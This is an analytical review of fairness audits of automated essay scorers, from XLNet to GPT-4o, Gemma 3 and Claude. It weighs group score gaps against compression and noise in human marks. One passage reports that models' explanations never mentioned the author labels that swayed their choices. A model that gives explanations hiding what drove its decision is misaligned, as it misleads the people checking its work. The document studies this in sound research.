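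The test doesn't show that XLNet uses a student's race when it marks an essay. Groups differ in their average marks, so any feature that predicts marks will also predict group to some extent, and Kwako and Ormerod didn't control for this. The figures are also rough. A separate network trained to predict a student's group from the essay itself should do at least as well as the frozen one, but on one prompt it was worse at identifying Black students, with an agreement of 0.10 against the frozen network's 0.21.

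### Ormerod's subgroup table

In 2025 Ormerod scored the same corpus with ModernBERT, a newer transformer for long texts. Its QWK was 0.860, almost the same as XLNet's, but its subgroup figures look far worse, including SMDs of −0.17 for Black students and −0.59 for English learners.

Ormerod's formula for the standardized mean difference (SMD) subtracts the average human score from the average machine score. By that definition, ModernBERT scores English learners nearly 0.7 points lower than human readers do. To do so, it would have to score about two thirds of their essays one point lower than the readers did, although its scores match the readers' exactly on 67% of all essays.

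The figures are easier to interpret relative to the whole student body, so the last column below shows how many standard deviations each group's average human score in Kwako and Ormerod's data is from the overall average.

| Group | Ormerod's SMD | Human average relative to all students |
|---|---|---|
| White | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Two or more races | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Black | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Hispanic | −0.25 | −0.21 |
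| Native American | −0.43 | −0.26 |
| Asian | +0.44 | +0.04 |
| English learners | −0.59 | −0.54 |
| Students with a disability | −0.51 | −0.52 |

Most of the figures match closely. The table therefore seems to show group score gaps, which the human marks also contain, and anyone who cites it as evidence of machine bias is probably making a mistake. (The Native American figure comes from only 73 test essays, so a mismatch there isn't surprising.)

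The figures for Asian students don't match, most likely because of an error in their average human score. Kwako and Ormerod report it as 3.37, but with that figure the averages for the racial groups combine to 3.27 for all students, while those for boys and girls combine to 3.32. Asian students also wrote by far the longest essays, averaging 504 words compared with 427 for White students. Ormerod's SMD implies an Asian average of about 3.83, which would remove most of the discrepancy.

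### Which gaps survive control for human score

The audits differ in whether they hold the human score equal when they compare groups:

| Source | Scorer | Group | Human score held equal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and Bridgeman | e-rater | Writers from mainland China | No | More than 0.5 SD above readers |
| Ramineni and Williamson | e-rater | African American writers | No | Below readers |
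| Litman and colleagues | Three engines | African American students | In CSD only | Depends on engine and measure |
| Yang and colleagues | Nine methods | Non-White students | In CSD only | Significant in 14 of 108 tests without control, 2 with it |
| Kwako and Ormerod | XLNet | Black students | Yes | 0.07 SD below White students |
| Kwako and Ormerod | XLNet | Hispanic students | Yes | 0.06 SD below White students |
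| Kwako and Ormerod | XLNet | Asian students | Yes | 0.07 SD above White students |
| Ormerod | ModernBERT | Black students | No | −0.17 SD, probably a score gap |

XLNet has the clearest gaps after controlling for human score. But some of each gap must come from noise in the human marks, which creates a false gap of (1 − reliability) × (difference in group averages).

Two readers marked each PERSUADE essay, and their QWK was 0.745, but the corpus includes only the final mark. If that mark is only as reliable as one reader's, its reliability is about 0.745. If it is as reliable as the average of two, the standard formula gives 2 × 0.745 / (1 + 0.745) = 0.85. Here is what noise alone would produce in each case, in standard deviations, using 3.83 as the Asian average:

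| Comparison | Gap in human marks | False gap from noise | XLNet's gap at equal human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | −0.26 | −0.04 to −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Hispanic minus White | −0.29 | −0.04 to −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Asian minus White | +0.35 | +0.05 to +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Girls minus boys | +0.20 | +0.03 to +0.05 | +0.06 |
| English learners minus others | −0.57 | −0.08 to −0.15 | −0.10 |
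| Disadvantaged minus other students | −0.58 | −0.08 to −0.15 | −0.10 |

In every row, noise would produce a gap in the same direction as the observed one and of roughly the same size. For Black students, it could account for between about half and nearly all of XLNet's gap. This calculation is too rough to rule out a small real bias of 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. It assumes that readers are equally consistent on every group's essays, and it uses averages across all the prompts, although groups didn't answer every prompt in equal numbers.

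If the Asian average really is 3.37, noise would produce a gap of about −0.01, and XLNet's +0.07 would need another explanation. An obvious one to test would be that XLNet favors long essays, as e-rater does.

More human marks per essay would help to show whether a gap of 0.07 standard deviations is real. The French exam audit, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, examines attributes such as native language, not race, but its second corpus has 961 essays, each marked by at least nine raters. If nine raters were as consistent as PERSUADE's, their average would have a reliability of about 0.96, and noise would create a false gap of only 4% of the difference between the groups' average human scores. For Black and White students in PERSUADE, that false gap would be 0.01 standard deviations, small enough to distinguish from a gap of 0.07.

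## Findings on race for large language models such as GPT-4o

XLNet gave Asian American students slightly higher scores than White students with the same human marks. GPT-4o seems to do the reverse. In an ETS test on essays from the same corpus, it marked Asian American students down more than any other group. Score compression could explain much of that larger drop, but it can't explain why Google's Gemma 3 scored speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese below European writers in the same score band.

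### The ETS test of GPT-4o

In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) gave GPT-4o 13,121 essays from PERSUADE 2.0. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, published the main figures from a June 2024 draft before the paper appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports*.

Students in grades 8 to 12 wrote the essays between 2015 and 2019 for state exams or classroom assessments, on questions such as whether schools should allow phones. GPT-4o received the same scoring guide as the human readers but no scored examples. Neither the model nor the readers had information about the students' race.

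On the 1–6 scale, the readers' marks averaged 3.7 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.8, an average error of −0.9. The error was −1.1 for Asian American students, whose average was 4.3 from the readers and 3.2 from GPT-4o, and about −0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students. Asian American students still had the highest average GPT-4o mark of any group.

A teacher could correct the general harshness by adding a point to every essay, but Asian American students would still score about 0.2 points lower, relative to other students, than they did with human readers. (The Hechinger Report puts the gap at a quarter of a point, presumably from unrounded figures.) Johnson and Zhang considered this extra penalty not terribly large, but too large to ignore.

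In a letter below the article, a reader argues that Black and Hispanic students fared worse. By the reader's calculation, GPT-4o gave them only 73% of their human marks, compared with 75% for Asian American students and 77% for White students. But a flat deduction takes a bigger share of a low mark than of a high one. Subtracting 0.9 leaves 73% of a 3.3 and 77% of a 3.9, so these percentages are what we would see if GPT-4o had subtracted 0.9 from every mark in all four groups.

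The draft also lists an adjusted difference for each group, which corrects for randomness in the human ratings. This randomness doesn't distort a group's average error, so the adjustment probably compares students with equal true scores, using a method like the one Johnson and McCaffrey proposed. The article's text discusses only the raw differences, which can't distinguish compression from a response to the writing itself.

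### Compression at the top of the scale

The readers gave 732 essays the top score of 6, while GPT-4o gave that score to three. Since Asian American students were the strongest writers in the sample, a shortage of top scores would hurt them most.

But the missing 6s alone don't seem to be enough to explain the gap. If Asian American students' human marks followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1, about 14% would have had a 6, compared with 5.6% of all students. If each essay with a human mark of 6 lost a full point more than other essays, the extra loss for Asian American students would be 0.14 − 0.056, or about 0.08 points. This is less than half the extra loss Johnson and Zhang found.

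GPT-4o was also harsh on essays just below the top. It gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that readers had given a 5, more than 9% of the whole sample. This suggests compression over a wider range, which we can model with a straight line of slope *b* through the two overall averages:

average GPT-4o score = 2.8 + *b* × (human score − 3.7)

Human raters marked Asian American students 0.6 points above average. In Kwako and Ormerod's sample from the same corpus, Black students' marks were about 0.3 points below White students'. The table shows the line's prediction for each group if GPT-4o responds only to essay quality.

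| Slope | Extra loss for Asian American students | Black students' loss compared with White students' |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no compression) | 0 | the same |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.06 smaller |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 smaller |
| Reported | 0.2 to 0.25 | about the same |

If GPT-4o's scores rose by only about 0.6 points for each additional point from human raters, that would account for the whole Asian American penalty. This would be strong compression, but it is consistent with the many essays that human raters scored 5 and GPT-4o scored 3, since the predicted average GPT-4o score for essays with a human score of 5 is 3.6.

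The second column of predictions fits less well, because Black and Hispanic students should have lost noticeably less than White students and didn't. Rounding could hide a difference of almost 0.1, but probably not more. If the percentages in the reader's letter are right, the gap in human marks was also wider than 0.3 points in this sample, which makes the straight line fit even worse.

At least two explanations could reconcile the figures. GPT-4o's scores might track human marks well in the middle of the scale but level off above 4, so only a group with many 5s and 6s would lose more points than the others. Or compression might have raised Black and Hispanic students' scores relative to White students' while something else lowered them by a similar amount, which would be a real bias that does not appear in the group averages.

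Comparing students at equal human scores would help to tell these apart. If compression is the only cause, GPT-4o should give Asian American and other students nearly the same average on essays that readers scored 4. Noise in the human scores would make the higher-scoring group's average slightly higher. With a slope of 0.6 and the reliability estimates used earlier for PERSUADE, Asian American students would appear ahead by 0.05 to 0.09 points. If they came out behind instead, neither compression nor noise could explain it, and the auditor should look for something in their writing that GPT-4o penalises.

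### Length, errors and other features of the writing

Length is one possible explanation, since Asian American students write the longest essays in PERSUADE. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that language models give higher scores than human readers do to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower scores to longer essays with minor spelling or grammar mistakes. The study tested six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and from Llama 2 to Llama 4, on about 5,300 essays by American school students and by undergraduates learning English. None of the models had special training for the task.

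If GPT-4o does the same, it would give lower marks to anyone who writes at length, whereas e-rater tends to overvalue long essays. But the finding doesn't clearly distinguish this from compression, in which a model pulls all scores toward the middle. Human readers give short, undeveloped essays low marks and tend to give long ones high marks, so compression would also make a model appear to favour short essays. Separating the two explanations requires comparing long and short essays with the same human mark.

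The direction of the errors in older systems is better evidence that scorers react to particular features. According to The Hechinger Report, a BERT-based program from a 2021 competition gave Asian American students higher scores than humans did on a reading comprehension test. Asian American students tend to do well on reading tests, so compression should have lowered their scores. A 2012 study found that e-rater inflated TOEFL essay scores for test takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, perhaps again because of memorised text.

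A language model might also pick up clues about the writer's background and respond to them. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* investigates this by asking a model to guess the writer's background.

The result may not extend even to other versions of ChatGPT. The Hechinger Report mentions a separate study from the University of California, Irvine and Arizona State University in which GPT-3.5 marked essays too high about as often as too low. That study didn't look at race, but a model without GPT-4o's general tendency to score essays too low could easily treat high-scoring groups differently.

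### The Learning Agency's test: scores or errors?

The Learning Agency also tested GPT-4o, on about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, and called demographic bias minimal. Yet it reported a "moderate" difference between Black and Asian students, with Cohen's *d* of 0.714. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.)

This is a group score gap. The Learning Agency calculated it from GPT-4o's scores without subtracting the human marks, and noted that the human marks showed the same pattern. Its ANOVA also compared GPT-4o's scores across racial groups, and a further test compared each group's average GPT-4o score with the model's overall average of 3.10. A scorer that copied the human readers perfectly would have produced gaps in all three comparisons.

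Human marks on similar essays show how large a gap to expect. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, list averages for 10,875 PERSUADE essays in which students respond to source texts, including one about exploring Venus that also appears in the Learning Agency's test:

| Group | Essays | Average human score | Standard deviation |
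|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 452 | 3.20 | 1.20 |
| White | 5,064 | 3.10 | 1.08 |
| Hispanic | 3,001 | 2.80 | 1.01 |
| Black | 1,868 | 2.58 | 0.95 |

The Black–Asian gap in the human scores is 0.62 points, or a *d* of about 0.62. GPT-4o's *d* of 0.714 is not evidence that it widened the gap, because its scores were less spread out than the human ones, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation produces a larger *d*. If GPT-4o's standard deviation was 0.8, for example, its gap was 0.57 points, slightly smaller than the human one.

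One of the Learning Agency's tests measured scoring error by comparing GPT-4o's average score with the human average within each group. The difference was statistically significant for every group except Asian/Pacific Islander and American Indian/Alaska Native students. All the differences were small or negligible by the usual conventions for Cohen's *d*.

Those conventions are much looser than the ones testing companies use. The Learning Agency treated a *d* of 0.5 as the smallest difference of practical importance, which is five times the SMD warning level of 0.10. The extra penalty in the ETS study was only about 0.2 standard deviations, so it would have counted as small by that standard. A finding of "minimal" differences therefore doesn't contradict Johnson and Zhang.

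The two tests also gave compression very different amounts to work with:

| | Johnson and Zhang | The Learning Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task | Argue a position, no source text | Argue from a source text |
| Marked examples in the model instruction | None | One for each score, plus how common each score is |
| 6s among the human marks | 5.6% | 0.61% |
| 6s from GPT-4o | 3 | 0 |
| Asian students' lead over the average human mark | 0.6 points | About 0.3 points, judging by similar essays |

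With a lead of 0.3 points and a slope of 0.6, compression would lower Asian students' scores by an extra 0.12 points, half as much as in the ETS study. The average human mark in Badola and colleagues' sample is about 2.9. If the Learning Agency's essays were similar, GPT-4o marked most groups slightly too high and Asian students about right. That would be a weaker version of the ETS pattern, in which Asian students do worse than others relative to their human marks. But the Asian group may simply have been too small for its difference to reach significance.

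The Learning Agency suggests comparing Black and Asian students whose work is equally good. Neither its own test nor the published ETS averages make this comparison, so it is still unknown whether GPT-4o scores equally good essays from the two groups differently.

In contrast, a small scoring model that Badola and colleagues trained on these essays, a version of DeBERTa, was too generous to every group by a similar amount. On 2,000 other essays, its SMDs ranged from +0.146 for White students to +0.178 for a combined group of Native American, multiracial and other students, with Black students at +0.148 and Asian students at +0.163. All of these exceed the 0.10 warning level, but they differ from each other by no more than about 0.03. The test included only 98 Asian students, so it could have missed a modest difference for that group.

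### Gemma 3 and first language

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (July 2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 trained on 480 marked TOEFL essays. The model scored all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, which were written for eight prompts that were not in its training data. TOEFL11 has only three bands of human marks, so the study compared the model's finer scores for writers in the same band.

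In every band, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher on average than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a 0–5 scale, the gap was about 0.2 points in the low band and 0.3 in the other two. The 11 languages also ranked in nearly the same order in each band.

Compression of scores toward the middle can't explain the model's low scores for East Asian writers. Human raters gave these writers lower marks than European writers, so compression would have raised their scores. The number of training essays doesn't explain the difference well either. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number (56 and 52), but the model marked Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

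The bands are a bigger problem. The high band covers human marks from 4 to 5, and European writers in it may average closer to 5 than other writers in it. The study says it can't distinguish this from bias, but we can roughly estimate each region's average mark within each band from the published shares of writers in each band, if we assume each region's true marks follow a bell curve. Noise in the human marks adds to the gap, because a European writer in a given band is more likely to be there because of harsh marking. The last column assumes the human marks have a reliability of 0.8.

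| Band | Gap in Gemma's scores | Expected gap from coarse bands | Expected gap from coarse bands and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Real differences in quality could explain between half and two thirds of the gap. The remaining 0.10 to 0.16 points might come from how the model responds to sentence structure, typical errors or ways of organising an argument. A different reliability or a lopsided distribution would change these numbers, and only the original TOEFL marks or new human marks could show how much of the gap reflects quality.

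German speakers have the largest positive offset with Gemma, and a study of GPT-3.5 gives this result some support. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), whose results the Gemma study discusses, trained GPT-3.5 on essays from the same corpus and found that it overmarked German speakers by 0.29 standard deviations, the most of the four language groups they tested. But both studies use the same human marks, so anything unusual in how TOEFL readers scored German speakers would affect both results.

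The offset changes who passes. Of the essays that human readers put in the low band, Gemma moved 52% of those by European writers into a higher band, against 34% of those by East Asian writers. Of the essays that human readers put in the high band, it kept 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

### What this means for an "Asian" group

An auditor who merged these writers into Asian and non-Asian groups could get quite different answers from the same scores. The offsets in the study, measured in standard deviations within a band, are −0.34 for Japanese and Korean, −0.23 for Chinese, −0.10 for Telugu and +0.29 for Hindi. Since each language has 1,100 essays, we can average them directly:

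| Languages counted as Asian | Asian average | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | −0.30 | +0.11 | −0.42 |
| The same plus Hindi and Telugu | −0.14 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| The same plus Turkish and Arabic | −0.14 | +0.24 | −0.38 |

An Asian group with equal numbers of Hindi and Japanese speakers would have an average offset of only −0.03, which would hide the offsets for each language. In the FCE audit by Oketch and colleagues, the lines for Asian and non-Asian writers nearly overlap on most types of writing, but the results aren't broken down by language, so offsets like these could be cancelling out.

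Asian writers lose marks in both the Gemma and ETS results, but the two groups of writers are very different, so the results may be unrelated. The Asian American students in PERSUADE attended school in the US, many of them presumably speak English as their first or strongest language, and they were the best writers in the sample. The Japanese and Korean speakers in TOEFL11 were applying to study in a foreign language and had some of the lowest marks. A model that penalises a sentence pattern carried over from Japanese might not affect a Japanese American student who has never used it. Conversely, a model that undermarks long, polished essays would hurt the American students and hardly affect most TOEFL candidates.

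### A comparison with a traditional engine

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) is one of the few studies to put language models and an older engine through the same fairness test. Using 541 essays by American third and fourth graders, it compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with the current version of Project Essay Grader (PEG), which combines more than 800 text features with a neural network. The study grouped students by whether they were English learners, as about 40% were, rather than by race, but it shows how the two kinds of scorer can fail differently.

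Accuracy depended heavily on the instruction. When the instruction gave the rubric and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's QWK was 0.46 and Claude's was 0.30. When it also described an experienced rater of young children's writing and included five scored essays, their QWKs rose to 0.72 and 0.69. PEG, trained on many earlier essays by children of the same ages, reached 0.76. Huang and Wilson ran the fairness regressions only on the best instruction.

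In the next table, the OSA and OSD columns show how much higher the outcome was for English learners, not the share of variation explained. Total scores range from 6 to 30, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Scorer | QWK, English learners | QWK, others | OSA | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 | 6.29* | 0.69* | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.08 | −0.21 | 0.010* |
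| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.24 | 0.009* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.50 | −0.35 | 0.016* |

PEG's errors were clearly larger for English learners than for other children, while GPT-4o's were about the same size for both groups. PEG still agreed with the human readers slightly better than GPT-4o did on English learners' essays, though its advantage was much larger on other children's essays. A school that chose GPT-4o for its more even accuracy would get less accurate scores for other children without getting more accurate ones for English learners.

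Huang and Wilson say that OSD uses absolute error, but their figures look more like signed errors. Claude's organisation marks, for example, had a slightly larger squared error for English learners but an OSD of −0.12. Absolute and squared errors rarely diverge like that on a five-point scale.

If the errors are signed, PEG overmarked English learners by 0.69 points relative to other children, and the effect was no longer significant at equal human scores, as expected when a scoring system compresses the marks of a lower-scoring group toward the average. The language models showed the opposite pattern. Their difference was not significant overall but was significant at equal human scores, which suggests that they gave English learners lower marks than other children whose essays the readers had rated equally. Noise in the human marks can also create such a gap. Two readers agreed at a QWK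 of 0.91 on the 57 essays they both marked, so the gap due to noise would be roughly 9% of the difference between the groups' human averages.

The contrast between PEG and Gemini on CSD is weaker than the asterisks suggest. English learner status explains 0.6% of the variation for PEG and 0.9% for Gemini. Only one of these figures passes the threshold for an asterisk, but 541 essays are too few to show that the two scorers differ.

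### Models released in 2026

No published audit seems to measure scoring error by race for any model released in 2026. The evidence on race comes mainly from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Newer models have since replaced it and the others in these studies. During Sunkavalli's 2026 audit, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off access before it could score the English essays.

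That audit included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but its essays have no demographic labels. It shows that newer models still compress scores on some writing tasks and spread them out on others. The same model could therefore lower a high-scoring group's marks on one exam and raise them on another.

Language models also seem to narrow the range of marks given to university essays. The University of Cambridge reports that, in a comparison across several British universities, every AI system scored essays worth 75 out of 100, a solid first-class mark, several points too low on average. If students from one group earn more firsts, this underscoring would affect that group more.

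Findings for GPT-4o are not a safe guide to its successors, because new versions of a model don't change in a consistent direction. On Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet became more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then much harsher in version 4.6. A uniform shift like that wouldn't create a racial gap in scoring error, but it would change how many essays get the highest or lowest possible score, and therefore how much compression disadvantages each group.

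## Whether the model detects the writer's group, and what narrows the gap

In ETS's test, GPT-4o marked Asian American students down more than others without any information about their race. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* found that Gemma 3 scored Japanese and Korean speakers below European writers in the same band, also without any information about their first language. Any part of these gaps that compression and noisy human marks don't explain must come from the text. The model might score essays differently because of features that are more common in one group's writing, such as missing articles, or it might infer the writer's group from those features and score the essay differently because of that. Teaching software could also state the writer's group in the prompt.

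How to narrow the gap depends on what causes it. Deleting names and student records stops a model from using stated identity, but it doesn't help a student who loses marks for leaving out "a" and "the".

### Changing the label or changing the text

A researcher can test whether the model reacts to stated identity by keeping the essay the same and changing the description of the writer. Any consistent change in the score must come from the description. The researcher can test whether the model reacts to the text by rewriting the essay and leaving out the writer's identity.

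Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, did the second kind of test. They wrote 20 argumentative answers in standard academic English and rewrote each one in three ways. Two language models marked every version from 1 to 10, with an instruction to judge only the content and ignore grammar and style. The marks fell anyway:

| Rewrite | Change with Llama 3.3 | Change with Qwen 2.5 |
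|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Similar rewrites of mathematics and programming answers made little difference to their scores. But it's hard to change only the style of an essay, and no human reader marked the rewritten versions separately. Readers on a real exam would probably take marks off for slang too, so the model's deduction would count as scoring error only if it were larger than theirs.

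This kind of test also can't separate a reaction to phrasing from a reaction to inferred identity, because non-native phrasing is itself a clue to who the writer is. Changing the text and the label together would separate them. In this invented example, a model gives an essay 4.0 in standard phrasing and 3.4 in non-native phrasing:

| Version of the essay | No identity stated | Model told the writer is a native speaker |
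|---|---|---|
| Standard phrasing | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Non-native phrasing, if the model penalises the phrasing | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Non-native phrasing, if the model penalises the inferred identity | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The last row assumes that the model gives the label more weight than the evidence in the text. No published study of essay marks seems to include this experiment.

### GPT-4o's guesses about first language and gender

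*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) had GPT-4o read 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics and guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native English speaker. GPT-4o scored the same essays in separate sessions. A regression then tested whether scoring error depended on the writer's group, on whether the guess was correct, and on the interaction of the two.

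GPT-4o guessed a gender for only 8% of the essays on average, and 92% of those guesses were correct. It guessed a language background for nearly all of the essays and was right 82% of the time. Most of the students were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate on five of the six topics. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant interaction, and standard errors are in brackets. The last column is calculated from the published coefficients.

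| Topic | Non-native writers | GPT-4o's accuracy | Always answering "native" | Interaction | Non-native minus native error, correct guesses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 26 of 875 | 87% | 97% | +0.338 (0.304) | −0.21 |
| Compulsory activities | 60 of 839 | 79% | 93% | −0.490* (0.203) | −0.19 |
| Phones at school | 32 of 813 | 79% | 96% | +0.662* (0.253) | +0.37 |
| Grades for activities | 37 of 807 | 75% | 95% | +0.080 (0.262) | −0.03 |
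| Community service | 32 of 760 | 84% | 96% | +0.612* (0.277) | +0.23 |
| Distance learning | 374 of 1,498 | 86% | 75% | +0.720* (0.099) | +0.24 |
| All six | 561 of 5,592 | 82% | 92% | +0.502* (0.074) | +0.42 |

(The percentages in the last row are averages over the six topics.)

On the essays about grades for activities, GPT-4o wrongly guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker about 190 times, but only 37 of the writers were non-native. At most 16% of the students it labelled non-native actually were. Some of these errors may come from how PERSUADE labels students. It records whether a school classed the student as an English learner, so a fluent student who speaks Spanish at home probably counts as native.

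For all six topics together, the regression was:

error = 0.457 − 0.084 × non-native − 0.163 × correct + 0.502 × non-native × correct

The first two variables are 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the terms gives an average error for each combination of writer and guess (ignoring the 1% or so of cases where GPT-4o was uncertain):

| | GPT-4o guessed "native" | GPT-4o guessed "non-native" |
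|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.37 | 0.71 |

These errors are signed, since some single-topic averages are negative, but the team doesn't state whether it subtracted the model's score from the human score or the reverse. GPT-4o marked PERSUADE essays far too low in the ETS test, so a positive figure here probably means it marked below the human readers.

In the table, errors are larger for essays that GPT-4o labelled non-native, whoever wrote them. The difference is 0.16 for native speakers and 0.34 for non-native speakers, and these add up to the interaction of 0.50. The team's conclusion, that errors for non-native speakers increase when GPT-4o correctly identifies them, is true but describes only part of this simpler pattern.

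If GPT-4o penalises grammar mistakes more heavily than human readers do, essays with many mistakes would have larger scoring errors, and the same mistakes would lead GPT-4o to guess "non-native" when asked. The table would then look the same even if GPT-4o never used the writer's background in scoring. The regression also leaves out the human score. If the positive figures in fact mean overmarking, compression could explain much of the pattern, since essays that look non-native tend to get low human marks.

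Pooling the topics exaggerates the gap as well. Among correctly identified students, the overall gap is 0.42, larger than on any single topic. Two thirds of the non-native writers wrote about distance learning, the topic where GPT-4o's errors were largest for everyone. Averaging the gaps within topics, weighted by the number of non-native writers, gives about 0.16. The interaction doesn't shrink in this way, but it varies a lot by topic. It is negative for the compulsory activities topic, and on four of the others it is based on fewer than 40 non-native writers.

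For gender, the overall interaction was close to zero (+0.036). It was significant on two topics, phones and community service, but GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender correctly only about 31 and 44 times on those. The regression gave rare cases extra weight, but weighting can't add information about them.

The team didn't test race, but Badola and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to infer it from sets of five essays, each set written by students of one group. Averaged over five groups, each model was right a little under a third of the time, compared with a fifth by chance. GPT-4 tended to answer "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", whichever group had written the essays. XLNet's internal states also carried much less information about race than about English learner status. A model that can barely infer race from five essays seems unlikely to penalise a student much for their race when scoring one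 essay, though it could still react to features that differ slightly between groups.

### Telling the model who wrote the text

In *BAIS*, Mishra (2023) describes an early experiment in which Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac gave ChatGPT identical student writing with different descriptions of the student. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the field, references to a low-income background or an underperforming public school were associated with lower scores. The order of the requests within a conversation also affected the scores, so an auditor should start a new session for each essay.

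Hints can have a small effect too. *genai is racist period* (2024), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, tested five models on two versions of a passage, one mentioning classical music and the other rap. All five gave the classical version a higher average score, by between 0.1 and 2.2 points out of 100, but only GPT-4 Turbo's difference of 1.7 was statistically significant. Every run used the same passage, so the test can't show how these models treat other students' writing.

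Two studies from a conference session in March 2026 used many more texts, apparently from the same 652 teenagers, who had taken part in a mental health trial. In *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored each teenager's writing out of 100 under four conditions. Compared with the text alone, the average scores changed as follows:

| Added to the text | Change in score |
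|---|---|
| Identity details | +2.22 |
| A rubric | −3.04 |
| Both | +0.50 (not significant) |

The study describes the two effects as offsetting each other, which might suggest that a rubric protects against the effect of identity. It doesn't seem to. With the rubric already there, adding identity details still raised scores by about 3.5 points. (If the 0.50 is an interaction term, the rise was about 2.7.)

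The study suggests that newer models may inflate scores for marginalised groups to appear fair, but the results by race don't really support this. White students gained 1.73 points, Hispanic students 1.75 and mixed-race students 2.16. Changes for Black and Asian students weren't significant, but that doesn't show they gained less. The p-value for Hispanic students implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, so differences of this size between groups could easily be due to chance. An equal rise for every group would make scores inaccurate without creating differences in error between groups.

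The study cannot isolate race either. The details also covered gender identity, sexual orientation, religion and social class, and the researchers made up the last two. Each text was labeled with its own writer's race, so a difference between groups could come from the label or from the writing. Giving every text each race label in turn would separate the two.

*Feedback or Filtering?*, the companion study, added Gemini 2.5 Pro and used no rubric. Scores were higher overall with identity details, and the increase was largest for Gemini, with an effect size of 1.01. That could mean scores rose by a full standard deviation, or that they rose by less but very consistently, if the study divided the average change by the spread of the changes. The models' explanations also shifted from emotional insight towards grammar and structure. The study doesn't report scores by race, and because most of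 the texts had no human marks, neither study can show which set of scores was closer to what readers would give.

A model's explanation is a poor way to check whether a label affected its decision. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts, then swapped labels between the texts. The labels included the author's age (old or young) and ethnicity (Black or White), but the author's education and the date of the text had the strongest effects. When the team swapped dates of 1950 and 2025 on answers to factual questions, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer changed by 30 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. The models had to choose one text from each pair, so a slight preference can reverse the result, and the figures don't translate into lost marks.

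### Feedback is not a mark

A student whose essay is scored accurately can still get worse feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE with and without an added sentence such as "The student is Black / African American."

Students labelled Black got more praise and more comments about personal experience, but fewer about evidence or unclear sentences. Comments focused more on correct English for students labelled Hispanic, and more on evidence and the structure of the argument for students labelled White.

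For each label, the researchers picked the 20 words that best distinguished its feedback, then measured how much of the feedback those words made up:

| Label | No label given | With that label | With the label "White" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

These increases are probably somewhat too large. The team seems to have chosen the words and counted them in the same feedback, so words that were common under a label by chance would add to the increase. Choosing the words from the feedback on half the essays and counting them in the rest would avoid this. When the team analysed the two writing prompts separately, only 24% to 38% of the top words for identity labels matched, although many of the others were near-synonyms.

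Names had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3. Education Week (2026) points out that it didn't include the newest models. The team didn't ask the models for marks, so the results can't show whether the labels would have affected marking.

### Adding group labels in training

In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ch'ng and Chua (2026) used ASAP 2.0 to test whether including each writer's group in the input makes a scorer fairer. They trained one model on the writing prompt and essay alone, and another with the student's race, gender, disability, English learner status and economic status written before the text.

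The labels made the scorer less accurate, with QWK falling from 0.727 to 0.656. They also raised the average score of every group:

| Group | Human score | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.32 |
| Black | 2.73 | 2.87 | 3.02 |
| Hispanic | 2.85 | 2.98 | 3.12 |
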